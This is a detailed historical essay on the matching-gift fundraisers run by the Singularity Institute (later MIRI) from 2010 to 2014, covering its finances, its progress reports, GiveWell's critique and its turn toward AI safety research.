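# The Singularity Institute's and MIRI's matching fundraisers and their progress reports, 2010–2014

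## How the matching drives worked, and the two drives of 2010

The Singularity Institute was an American nonprofit that worked on the safety of smarter-than-human AI from its founding in 2000. At the time, people often called it SIAI, for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and also changed the name in its old blog posts, so "MIRI" now appears in announcements that predate the name. Between 2010 and 2014 the institute paid for much of its work through summer and winter fundraisers. In most of them, a few larger donors promised to match other gifts dollar for dollar. In its appeals, the institute usually described its recent work and what it would do with new money.

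For its first years, the institute told the US tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2010 it was not yet trying to build one. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009) describes Friendly AI, meaning AI that acts well because its goals match human values, as a subject of study that draws on decision theory, computer science and psychology. The institute also ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, and housed Visiting Fellows, who came for two or three months to work on research questions.

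The best picture of the institute's finances comes from notes by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on a February 2011 interview, mainly with Jasen Murray, who ran the Fellows program. Four full-time salaries came to about $226,000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, earned $80,000, its president Michael Vassar $60,000, its chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The Fellows cost another $15,000 a month. Murray put total spending at around $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half. Thiel had also backed matching drives in 2006 and in 2007, when he pledged $200,000 towards a $400,000 challenge and offered $50,000 more if half of it came in within 45 days, as Fight Aging!'s *A Little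 Friendly Cooperative Competition* recorded.

### What a match promises

A one-for-one match has a cap and a deadline. If sponsors pledge to match up to $100,000 in gifts until the end of February, a $100 gift in January brings in another $100 from them. The matching stops once other donors have given $100,000 in total or February ends. At a December 2010 event for eight unconventional nonprofits, including the institute, Thiel instead matched each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation, according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*.

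Whether the match doubles anything depends on what the sponsor would have done without it. A match is counterfactual if the sponsor's money would not otherwise have reached the charity:

- The sponsor would have kept the $100. A donor's $100 then moves $200 to the charity.
- The sponsor would have given the $100 anyway. A donor's $100 then moves $100.

Readers of LessWrong, the rationality forum where many of the institute's supporters gathered, argued about this during the drives. One complained in the winter of 2010–11 that it was close to blackmail for sponsors with money to spare to withhold it unless others gave in time. Another answered that the position was the same for both sides. Suppose a person values a dollar of his own at 1 and a dollar in the institute's account at *v*. If he gives alone, he gains *v* − 1, which is a loss when *v* is below 1. If his dollar brings in a second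 one, he gains 2*v* − 1, which is positive when *v* is above one half. A match therefore lets two people whose *v* is between one half and 1 agree to give together, though each would keep his money if acting alone.

That works for people in the middle range. It does not apply to a sponsor whose *v* is above 1, because he gives regardless, and the sponsors here were largely people who already supported the institute. During the summer 2011 drive a reader asked the obvious question: if the challenge failed, had the regular donors signed an agreement to blow the money on a giant party? One sponsor replied with something like that. He had $1,100 in the pool, and if the drive reached only 80% of its target he would give 80% of his pledge and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have held. That is a counterfactual match, though he called the plan non-binding and his share was about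 1% of the pool. (Whether matching draws out more money in the first place is a separate question, and one for experiments.)

### The public support test

Tax law provided a second answer to the party question. A reader pasted in a passage on why small gifts matter, which ended with a warning that the Singularity Institute was "running short on public support". The passage was unsigned, but the phrases "our total support" and "our major supporters" show that it was the institute's own statement rather than the reader's guess.

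The rule behind it is a real one in US law, which treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for an exception, as the IRS (2008) explained when it revised its regulations. Charities that rely on donations usually qualify by passing the public support test. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* gives the threshold as one-third of support from the general public, measured over five years. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2008), a charity that misses this threshold can still qualify at 10% if it can establish that it normally gets a substantial part of its support from the public or from government. Well-Fed World's *Calculating Public Support & Large “Excess” Contributions* explains that anything one person gives beyond 2% of the charity's total revenue doesn't count as public support.

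A charity might receive $2.5 million in five years, with $1.25 million from one donor, $200,000 from each of four others, and $450,000 from small donors. Each of the five large donors counts for only 2% of the total, or $50,000, which adds up to $250,000. The small gifts count in full. Public support is therefore $700,000, or 28% of the total, which is below a third.

If the charity raises another $200,000 in small gifts, the total is $2.7 million, the 2% limit rises to $54,000, and public support is $920,000, or 34%, so the charity passes. If the biggest donor gives the $200,000 instead, public support is $720,000 and the share falls to under 27%.

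The institute's statement had two small errors. It gave the measuring period as four years, though the 2008 regulations had already made it five, and it said the law prohibits too much support from big donors, though failing the test instead changes a charity's legal status. Its main point holds, because a charity right at the one-third line can accept about two more dollars from large donors for each extra dollar in small gifts and still pass.

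That gave the institute a reason to want small donors whether or not the sponsors were bluffing. Thiel could hardly have caused the shortage alone. If he had given half of all income over the period and everyone else had given small sums, about 52% would still have counted as public. A fair amount of the money he didn't give must therefore have come from other large donors.

### The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge

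The institute opened its first drive of the period on 23 December 2009. Five sponsors (Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik) put up $100,000 to match gifts until 28 February 2010. If the gifts reached that amount, the institute would raise $200,000, about 40% of a year's spending at the rate Murray later gave.

Donors could also earmark a gift for one of the grant proposals the institute had posted, many of which were for academic papers. Once a proposal was fully funded, it became an active project to which the institute was, in MIRI's words, "publicly committed". Some of the other proposals would go ahead on general funds, but many would not. The blogger Razib Khan, in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, quoted the institute as saying that it had put more detail about its work online than ever before.

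*SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a post on a utilitarian blog, reproduced the institute's itemized budget for a paper on anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. The institute started from its standard 1.25 person-months per conference paper and multiplied by 1.5 because this one covered many topics, which gave 1.9 months. At $2,400 per researcher-month, that came to $4,560. Conference fees, flights and a motel added $1,400, for a total of $5,960. Anyone giving $1,000 or more could contact Salamon about a new topic. The blogger, who was already funding a series of papers through a gift to the institute, suggested a study of which kinds of suffering computation people decide to care about.

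With days to go, the drive was $11,840 short. It reached its goal on the last day, and the institute thanked its donors in *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!*. Of the $100,000 donors gave, $78,455 went to the general fund. That leaves $21,545, a little over a fifth, for earmarked projects, enough for three or four papers at $5,960 each.

In June 2011 someone on LessWrong asked what had happened to them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with Salamon at the institute, went through the list.

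| Proposal | State in June 2011, by Shulman's account |
|---|---|
| The coherence of human goals | Paper at AGI-10, a 2010 conference on general AI |
| Software minds and endogenous growth | Paper at a 2010 conference; no journal article yet |
| Containing superintelligence | Accepted by a conference that then fell through; looking for a new venue |
| Whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain as software) and general AI | Late; submitted to a journal's special issue |
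| Collective action problems and AI risk | Submitted as a chapter for a book, *The Singularity Hypothesis* |
| AI risk as philanthropy | The outside author never delivered; a second person had not finished it |
| Singularity FAQ | A version existed |

Shulman blamed the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. The institute had underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people, including Visiting Fellows, to make progress on the papers. He added that most donors had not wanted to fund particular projects. The money had gone primarily to the general fund, and only two papers had received specific funding. Under its own rule, the institute had therefore publicly committed to very little of the list. One of the two finished conference papers, the one on software minds, was apparently not among those that donors had specifically funded.

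Shulman's account is candid, though he had every reason to present things well, and the record is better than a count of journal articles would suggest. The institute was not responsible for the cancelled conference, but its poor reporting to donors is harder to excuse. It had planned a system for telling donors how their projects were going, and Shulman wrote that its delivery had "failed badly". By the following winter's drive, a LessWrong reader was asking why the list of proposals had disappeared from the website. A donor who had chosen a paper in January 2010 would have had trouble finding out a year later which proposals had been on offer.

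### The paper on AI risk as philanthropy

This item is worth following because it was an argument to donors that money spent on AI risk does more good than money spent elsewhere. One donor to the 2010 drive considered earmarking $500 for a paper on how many lives a dollar could save through a friendly Singularity, but decided that the institute could better judge how to use the money.

The institute gave the AI-risk paper to an outside author, who delivered nothing, and then to someone else, who was still working on it in June 2011. That summer, the plans in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* included "well-researched documents" making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy. (Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or something comparably final.) In December, the institute's Louie Helm, signing as Louie (2011), listed one such document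 among the coming year's plans in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. This was very probably the same promised paper, though its subject had widened from AI to existential risk in general.

It is unclear what happened after that. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director, defended the institute as a target of optimal philanthropy in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, which discusses some of the same topics. But it is a reply to one critic, and there is no sign that he meant it to replace the paper. The institute was still asking for money on the basis of the paper two years after first offering it to donors.

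### The Tallinn–Evans challenge

The second drive ran from December 2010 to 20 January 2011, with a cap of $125,000. Its two sponsors were Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans. Tallinn, an Estonian founder of Skype and the investment firm Ambient Sound Investments, was a fairly recent supporter. Evans, chief executive of the mobile-app startup Quinly, had given for years and had been one of the five sponsors of the previous drive.

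The institute addressed its appeal, *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as getting the most expected future benefit from each charitable dollar. It argued that intelligent systems that design still more intelligent successors could set off an "intelligence explosion", which could change the world as much as the arrival of human intelligence did, for better or worse. Careful work beforehand could influence the outcome, it said, so a gift offered an extraordinary chance to make a difference. Tallinn added that people had "only one shot at getting the transition right", and that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously.

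A sceptic would question the step from "this matters enormously" to "money given here will help", and the institute supported it mostly by listing its activities. It had gone from three resident researchers to as many as four. Its people had given over a dozen presentations at half a dozen conferences, more than 600 people had come to the Summit in San Francisco, and a first draft of a book on rationality was done. The institute did not tell donors how the previous winter's papers were progressing. Kaj Sotala, a former Visiting Fellow who reposted the appeal on LessWrong, said more directly that the institute was "finally starting to get its paper-writing machinery into gear".

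Readers announced their gifts in the comments under his post. One gave $2,700, the balance of his bank account, and had to reassure the others that he had savings, a secure job and a plan. Others gave $1,370, 500 euros or £10. One offered $500 if somebody would double-match it, and somebody put up $1,000. Readers rewarded the announcements with karma, the site's points, and one wondered whether the institute had found a way to sell it. Early on, a donor added up the gifts in the comments and got about $6,700, most of the $8,500 then shown on the official progress bar.

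Some of this was plainly new money. One donor said, as praise, that social pressure had led him to give a little extra. Other comments point to gifts that changed only in timing, which would not increase the institute's income over a full year. A reader who had made his annual donation a few days too early promised to make his 2011 gift before 20 January, and another resolved always to check whether a match was about to start before giving again. MIRI announced that the drive had met its target, with donors giving the full $125,000 and sponsors matching it for a total of $250,000.

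### GiveWell's interview and the quarrel over it

Karnofsky had already written about the institute in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He said that AI carried enormous risks and upsides that deserved serious discussion, but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In the February 2011 interview, only weeks after the Tallinn–Evans drive closed, he asked whether substantially more funding would let the institute substantially expand. He was told that it did not "have immediate plans for more funding".

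Vassar wanted money for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on topics such as nutrition, though the panel might not be part of the institute. The institute might also spend money on better living and working space. It liked to hold a small surplus in case it found someone worth hiring, and a real project to build Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year if the groundwork and the team were ever in place. Karnofsky concluded that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. The remaining question was whether GiveWell should tell existing donors to keep giving or to stop.

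He accepted many of the institute's more controversial premises, including that unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he had doubts about the team. He saw little that he considered impressive, meaning something many people have tried to do and few have managed, such as patents, commercially viable inventions, or publications outside philosophy. The mission did not strictly require any of these, but he thought people with rare insight should be able to turn it into some achievement that outsiders could recognise, and that trying would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions.

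The institute replied that it had changed direction several times, for example when Yudkowsky dropped a programming language called Flare after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. It also said that publishing what it knew about building general AI might help someone build the dangerous kind first. Karnofsky thought this worry didn't apply to plenty of harmless fields, such as speech recognition and translation, and the institute disagreed. Both rejected "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that a tiny chance of a vast benefit is enough to oblige a person to pay. The institute cited Thiel, its biggest donor, and Tallinn, its newest sponsor, as outside endorsers.

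During the institute's next winter drive, a LessWrong reader told would-be donors to read the notes first. Muehlhauser, who had published a strategic plan since the notes came out, replied that Murray's answers were problematic, did not represent the institute well, and were out of date. Louie Helm objected much more strongly, writing that calling the notes an interview with the institute was a lie. He said that Murray had been running a student summer program and knew nothing about the finances, that Karnofsky had picked him unilaterally, and that no one in charge had seen the notes before they were posted.

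Karnofsky replied that he had written to Vassar, the president, to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Another associate, Justin Shovelain, had sat in, as had a donor. Murray had then commented on the notes and asked Karnofsky to run them past Willey and Vassar. Both had sent corrections, which Karnofsky had included. He offered to hold a new conversation about funding and publish that as well. Helm thanked him and admitted to having known none of this.

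The notes support Karnofsky on the main point. They credit Murray and Willey, but not Vassar, with comments and corrections, and they quote an email from Willey giving gross receipts for 2009 as $631,794. So the chief operating officer had gone over the finances, and the notes still said the institute had no immediate plans for more money. Muehlhauser's milder complaint is better founded. The head of a fellowship program was an odd choice to speak for the budget, and by December 2011 the institute did have a published plan. Karnofsky was still not persuaded. He wrote on GiveWell's blog in January 2012 that the institute's representatives had since implied they could use more funding, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

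## 2011 to mid-2012: a published plan and a first check against it

### The summer 2011 challenge

The institute opened its next drive on 22 July 2011 with another $125,000 match, running until the end of August. Tallinn and Evans had supplied all of the previous pool. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists nineteen backers for this one, an average of about $6,600 each. They included a company called Quixey, a couple, and somebody using the name Clippy.

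The list of sponsors was longer, but these were people close to the institute who would probably have given it a good part of the money anyway. Evans was a sponsor for the third drive in a row. Brian Cartmell had given $75,000 and Rob Zahra $123,000 in 2007. Louie Helm had arrived as an intern in April and became director of development in September. Quixey's chief executive, Tomer Kagan, joined the board in December, and Kevin Fischer joined in January.

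The appeal covered the eighteen months since the start of 2010, so it repeated some items from the Tallinn–Evans appeal, such as the 2010 Summit. It also listed seven research papers, smaller Summits in Australia and Salt Lake City, and help for the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on the Singularity that had set off an academic debate. The institute had also started a Research Associates program for unpaid outside researchers. In the coming year it planned a Summit in New York, three chapters for *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a clearer website, more associates, and new income from grants and a branded credit card. It also promised a list of open problems in Friendly AI.

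One of the accomplishments was the Rationality Minicamp, a one-week course in clear thinking that the institute called "wildly successful". A LessWrong reader objected that the institute had offered no evidence for this. Another complained that the deadline created artificial urgency. That complaint is fair unless the matching donors would have given less if others hadn't donated by the deadline, because the institute would need money in September as much as in August.

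The deadline does seem to have prompted people to give, though. Donors reached the $125,000 target near midnight on 29 August, two days early, bringing the total with matching to $250,000, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). In the comments on the LessWrong post announcing this, *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011), a reader recalled giving about two weeks earlier, when less than $30,000 had been raised. If that is right, some $95,000 came in during the last two weeks. Another commenter wondered how the timing of the surge compared with Yudkowsky's announcement about the update schedule of his Harry Potter fan fiction, which would be a different explanation from the deadline.

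### Reinhart reads the tax returns

GiveWell's interview had depended on what people at the institute told Karnofsky. For *SIAI - An Examination* (2011), Brandon Reinhart, who had no connection to the institute and had never given to it, worked mainly from its tax returns. He downloaded the filings for 2002 to 2009 and put the figures in a spreadsheet. Four of his expectations turned out to be wrong: that the organisation lost money, that the Summit lost money, that Yudkowsky's salary was around $70,000 and that there was a broad base of small donors.

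The institute had run a surplus every year except 2008, but its reserves would not cover a full year of spending. The Summit made money in 2010. Yudkowsky earned somewhat more than Reinhart had guessed. A few large donors supplied most of the income. In 2007, Thiel, Cartmell and Zahra gave a total of $323,000. The returns also recorded a theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of the $541,080 budget Karnofsky later gave for that year. The institute was seeking restitution in court.

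Reinhart advised the institute to move somewhere cheaper, save more, itemise its program spending and tell supporters what its researchers were working on. He knew that he could not judge the quality of the research from tax returns, and he left for later the question of where the institute was limited only by a lack of cash. He still concluded that he should donate. A year later he was one of four sponsors of a $150,000 match, and of all the sponsors in these drives, he is the most likely to have contributed new money.

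### The plan and the monthly reports

That August the institute published the kind of document that GiveWell's interviewer had found missing. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) set out twenty numbered goals, none with a date, under three strategies: solve research problems in Friendly AI, gather people and money, and run the organisation better. An outsider could check some of the goals, such as publishing a whistleblower policy or having staff keep work logs, but others, such as "Continue targeted interactions with the public", were too vague for the institute to fail at.

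The plan also described what the institute would do at two levels of funding. If income held steady, the Summit could keep growing without extra money, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI, and four to eight more associates would join. If fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed there, the institute would:

- hire two more full-time researchers;
- run a two-week summer program for students at the level of the mathematics olympiads;
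- offer large prizes for solving important problems;
- host professors on sabbatical, and hold workshops.

This answered Karnofsky's question about more funding, but only in broad terms. The increase in funding was as large as Murray's estimate of a year's spending, and none of the items had a price, so a donor with $1,000 in August 2011 could not tell what the money would add. In 2010, donors could see that a paper on anthropics would cost $5,960.

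Vassar, who had signed the plan's opening letter, moved on that autumn to help found the company Personalized Medicine, and Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November. Muehlhauser had come as an intern in April and joined the staff as a researcher in September, and he had never managed anything. He later described his method as reading what experts said about a problem, asking people who had solved it, and doing what they told him. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said that nobody there had asked for their advice before.

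In January 2012 he began publishing monthly reports. He opened *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) by saying that supporters often told him they thought the people were smart and the mission important, but asked "what exactly are they doing these days?" He agreed that the institute had communicated badly. He reported that in December Helm had finished a donor database and the media director, Michael Anissimov, had written thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors. A long-time donor was training as treasurer so that someone outside the staff would oversee the finances. Google had raised its free advertising for the institute from $10,000 to $40,000 a month. The institute had also finished its 2010 tax return and sent it to Reinhart.

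MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) followed the same pattern. It reported that four new associates, including Paul Christiano, had joined and that the Visiting Fellows program had restarted with one or two guests at a time. These reports would have made it much easier for the donors of 2010 to find out what had happened to the papers. They were less useful for measuring progress, because many of the research entries recorded only that someone had continued work on an article, without an expected completion date. By July 2012, a newsletter had replaced them.

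### A winter drive without a match

That December, the institute had more than a year's payroll in the bank. *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (Anissimov, 2011) put the balance at roughly $500,000 and the annual payroll at about $350,000 for seven staff. The October Summit had brought in over $300,000, a third of it from Tallinn, a third from other donors and a third from tickets. Anissimov wrote that this was almost enough to get through the next year without adding researchers.

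The winter drive opened on 27 December with a goal of $100,000 and a deadline of 20 January. There is no sign that it was a matching challenge, though people often group it with them. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) does not mention a match, and neither do the post announcing the result, the LessWrong appeal or the two monthly reports. The institute put the match in the first sentence of its summer announcements, so it would very likely have mentioned one here.

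Donations came in slowly. Louie told LessWrong that the drive had reached only 20% of its goal. By mid-January it had raised a little over $40,000, and the January report gave a new deadline of 20 February, with about $30,000 still to raise. MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) reports a final total of $143,048.84 from 101 donors in 56 days, an average of about $1,400 each. It gives the closing date as 20 February but doesn't mention that the original deadline was a month earlier. The drive would very likely have missed its goal under that deadline.

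All six plans in the winter appeal had been in the summer one, several almost word for word. The three book chapters had dropped off the list because the institute had written them. One LessWrong reader thought the list made too weak a case for donating. Holding the Summit came first, but he knew that the Summit generally broke even or made a little money, so "my marginal dollar will not make or break the Summit". He thought a website redesign was probably useful but hardly exciting enough to come second. He wanted the institute to explain why its work was the best use of someone's charity dollars, and he drafted some copy himself.

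He was right about the Summit. Reinhart had found the surplus in the tax figures, and the institute's plan said that the event could grow without additional funds. The large gifts the Summit attracted are a good reason to hold it, but they don't justify donating money to run it.

The winter result also gives a little reason to doubt that matching increases donations. Donors gave $143,000 without a match, while donors other than the sponsors gave $125,000 in the matched drive the summer before and $150,000 in the one the summer after. But the summer totals stop at the cap, the winter drive included year-end gifts and ran a month longer than planned, and some of the 101 donors might otherwise have been sponsors. I would not put much weight on the comparison in either direction.

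### Karnofsky's case for withholding money

On 11 May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky went beyond declining to recommend the institute and argued that, given its finances at the time, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. He did not want to take this to the extreme, because he thought the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which they recommend grants later, and wait for a better organisation.

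He thought the incentive this created would be enough to justify it. He also believed that the institute's work might do harm. He expected an extremely powerful AI built to pursue even a carefully designed "Friendly" goal to turn out disastrously more than 90% of the time. He thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best options and displays them, as Google Maps does with routes, and leaves the acting to people. He thought the institute's theory would most likely be irrelevant, but if it had any effect, he expected it to raise the risk.

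His complaints about the organisation included the 2009 theft, weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and staff who seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI theory. He called the strategic plan and monthly updates an improvement in transparency, but the only measures he saw the institute agreeing to be judged by were still either basic, like a new website, or vague, like more papers.

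Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had never answered in clear writing. In his full reply, he argued against withholding money from the institute because its productivity was improving quickly and reforming it would be easier than building a replacement with the same supporters and experience. He also pointed out that the charity holding a donor-advised fund need not spend the money as the donor wishes, though it often does. On the mismatch between goals and activities, he said that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and that the institute had to build a movement before it could raise that much.

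The two men disagreed most deeply about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser compared it with the very few other groups working on AI risk, while Karnofsky compared it with every organisation that asks for donations and did not accept that high stakes excused a weaker organisation.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed. He replied that many of the changes had cost very little, and that others had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant that neither he nor the people he had hoped would run the institute had managed to do it well, and that donations had kept it going long enough to find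 Muehlhauser. That account is plausible, but none of the appeals had offered this to donors.

### The summer 2012 challenge

The next match was for up to $150,000 in gifts made by 31 July. On the drive's page, MIRI (2012) named Tallinn, Kagan, Alexei Andreev and Reinhart as the four sponsors. One of them sat on the institute's board. The average share per sponsor rose from about $6,600 in the previous match to $37,500.

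Donors could now earmark a gift for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the new organisation taking over the institute's rationality teaching. The institute promised to spend those gifts only on CFAR and all others only on Singularity research and outreach. When a LessWrong reader asked about the matching money, Muehlhauser said it would be earmarked the same way.

CFAR's part of the appeal also partly answered the complaint about the "wildly successful" camp. People at its May retreat had rated how glad they were to have come at 9.4 out of 10. The rating measures enjoyment more than gains in rationality, but CFAR had also begun a one-year randomised study comparing people from its June camp with a control group.

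Some LessWrong regulars had not heard about the drive until late July, when Muehlhauser posted *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). The drive had raised $70,000 by then. Donors gave the other $80,000 by about 6pm on 29 July, bringing the total with matching funds to $300,000, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). One donor had given twice as much as in earlier drives, saying that the institute seemed to be maturing and that he was impressed by the responses to Karnofsky. Another gave $6,000 to CFAR after the match was full because he thought both organisations could still make good use of money.

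### The plan, one year on

In late July Muehlhauser reviewed the strategic plan goal by goal on LessWrong. He recalled hoping to do most of it by the end of 2012. The middle column below sorts his answers into rough grades.

| Goal | State | Muehlhauser's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Clarify the open problems | Partly met | A first list was out, with a fuller series to come |
| 1.2 Recruit researchers | Met | Half a dozen associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers |
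| 1.3 Solve problems in Friendly AI theory | Barely begun | He had never expected this by the end of 2012 |
| 1.4 Estimate the level of AI risk | Mostly undone | No cash to hire a researcher for it |
| 2.1 Run the Summit | Met | Gained corporate sponsors; financing for a European Summit fell through |
| 2.2 Cultivate LessWrong | Met | All five subgoals |
| 2.3 Publish academic work | Met | Peer-reviewed output for 2012 already exceeded that of every earlier year put together |
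| 2.4 Build ties with allied movements | Met | Mostly invisible work, including dozens of hours by Shulman |
| 2.5 Expand the volunteer program | Met | Volunteers were doing two to five times as much each month |
| 2.6 Improve the website | Met | New site; videos and articles for other sites were not worth the cost |
| 2.7 Apply for grants | Postponed | The institute needed fixing first |
| 2.8 Reach the public | Mostly undone | Yudkowsky's rationality books were on hold |
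| 2.9 Look after donors | Met | New database, regular updates, current donor list |
| 3.1 Encourage a rationality organisation | Met | CFAR, perhaps the year's most impressive achievement |
| 3.2 Follow a charity rater's guidelines | Partly met | Six of nine subgoals; he had dropped the plan for five independent board members |
| 3.3 Orient new staff | Partly met | Materials in preparation |
| 3.4 Secure lines of credit | Met | Done |
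| 3.5 Earn more on reserves | Met | A high-interest savings account, for a start |
| 3.6 Keep staff standards high | Partly met | Work logs, but no job descriptions |
| 3.7 Advertise jobs | Met | Under way for several months |

That makes twelve goals met, four partly met and four hardly touched. So the institute was accurate when it told donors on its fundraising page that it had achieved "most of the near-term goals" in the plan. But the successes were mostly in outreach and administration. The four research goals came first in the plan and were closest to the mission, but the institute had fully met only the one about recruiting.

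The page gave eleven examples of success and no failures. According to the page, the institute had outlined the open research problems, but Muehlhauser wrote in his review that it had done so "to some degree". He also thought the institute was a bit behind where he had hoped it would be, largely because CFAR had taken so much effort. Fundraising had been a challenge, he wrote, and one donor had never paid a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. He did not say whether the pledge was part of a matching pool. He wrote that the institute had been "in pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived, and that several gaps remained.

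What donors learned of this depended on where they read about the drive. On LessWrong, Muehlhauser put the page's claim and his own harsher summary in the same post, directly above the request for money. Newsletter subscribers got a link to the full review and an excerpt. The excerpt showed the four top priorities marked as done and included the admission about being behind, but it left out the unpaid pledge and the phrase "bad shape". Donors who read only the fundraising page saw only the successes.

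LessWrong readers also got the most specific request, which was for money to hire one or two people Muehlhauser knew who could turn Yudkowsky's ideas into technical papers. They wanted the job, and he hoped to start them in September, but the institute did not have the cash.

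## Late 2012 and 2013: the turn to research and Peter Thiel's three-for-one match

### The winter 2012 challenge

The institute opened its next drive on 6 December 2012 with a match of up to $115,000. Eight people put up the money, several of them close to the institute. Evans was backing his fourth match, Kevin Fischer sat on the board, and Mihály Bárász had just spent a week at the institute's headquarters working on Friendly AI. The other five were Michael Blume, Jeff Bone, Guy Srinivasan, Rob Zahra and Alexei Andreev.

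MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) set a deadline of 5 January 2013, but the Singularity Institute (2012) extended it to 20 January on LessWrong. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reports that donors gave the full $115,000, for a total of $230,000 with the match. As in the previous winter, the institute announced the result without mentioning the extension. Keeping the offer open for two more weeks suggests that the sponsors weren't prepared to withhold their money if others were slow to give.

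One LessWrong reader reported giving $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier in the year, for a total that exceeded the whole matching pool. Another comment mentions a $20,000 cheque from someone "excited about the pivot to research". If these were two people, their $20,000 gifts made up over a third of what donors gave. The first comment had 27 karma points when one about a $20 gift had nine, and a reader complained that something was wrong with the exchange rate between dollars and karma.

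### From building a movement to research

The main news in the appeal was the pivot to research. The institute wrote that for twelve years it had largely been building a movement through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs. It said the movement was now big enough to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", and that a much larger share of the money would go to research in 2013. CFAR, by now a separate organisation, would carry on the rationality training.

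The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) explained that Singularity University had bought the Summit and that the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse it with the university. The institute was still asking for money after selling its best-known asset because it was putting most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a future Friendly AI team, so the sale would not pay for daily operations. It was also giving up a source of income. The appeal did not give the sale price.

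The appeal didn't say what share of spending went to research, so donors had no baseline for the promised increase. They could look at results, and an early one was good. For a week in November, Yudkowsky, Bárász, Paul Christiano and Marcello Herreshoff had worked on a single Friendly AI problem, mostly to learn what team size worked best and whether the problem was tractable. They estimated that they had made one to three papers' worth of progress. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which the institute released in 2013, grew out of that week.

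In the appeal, the institute told donors that many qualified researchers were available to hire "if we can afford to hire them". That claim looks worse in hindsight. In its review of 2014, MIRI recalled starting that year with "very few people available to do the work" and just one full-time technical researcher. Two more, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, joined in April 2014, sixteen months after the appeal. Donations had grown a great deal by then, so money was probably not the only obstacle to hiring.

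Muehlhauser gave his reasons for the change in an October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, which MIRI (2014) published. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress. He also expected technical work to attract more capable people and more interest from academics than strategy research did. He expected it to produce some strategic insights he could not get from "a philosopher's chair" as well. Other groups, including CFAR, could now do the community-building.

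Steinhardt was unsure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He and Amodei also doubted that a safe AI had to be built for safety from the ground up. This disagreement mattered to donors because research on designing such a system from scratch is worth much less if developers can make ordinary machine-learning systems safe later. Yudkowsky had little hope that handing a set of results to a careless AI project would make its system safe. He wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves.

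### The institute or CFAR?

Under the winter 2012 appeal, a reader with some savings asked which organisation to give to. The reader had seen Yudkowsky's request for donations to CFAR and heard a rumour that the institute was steering people there. This seemed odd, because an institute turning to technical work should have had less use for CFAR.

Yudkowsky replied that a dollar would probably do more good at CFAR just then. He hoped CFAR would eventually have its own supporters, and said people who mainly wanted to reduce existential risk should then give to the institute. But CFAR was young and had very little funding, and the institute needed CFAR to succeed.

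The institute had already given CFAR money and expected to lend it more, so a gift to one might only change how much passed between them. Yudkowsky said the institute transferred money in round sums and would not adjust them for a gift of around $2,000, so the donor's choice would make a difference. His estimate was so uncertain that his own position was close to flipping a coin. He added that if one organisation filled its match, donors should probably give to the other.

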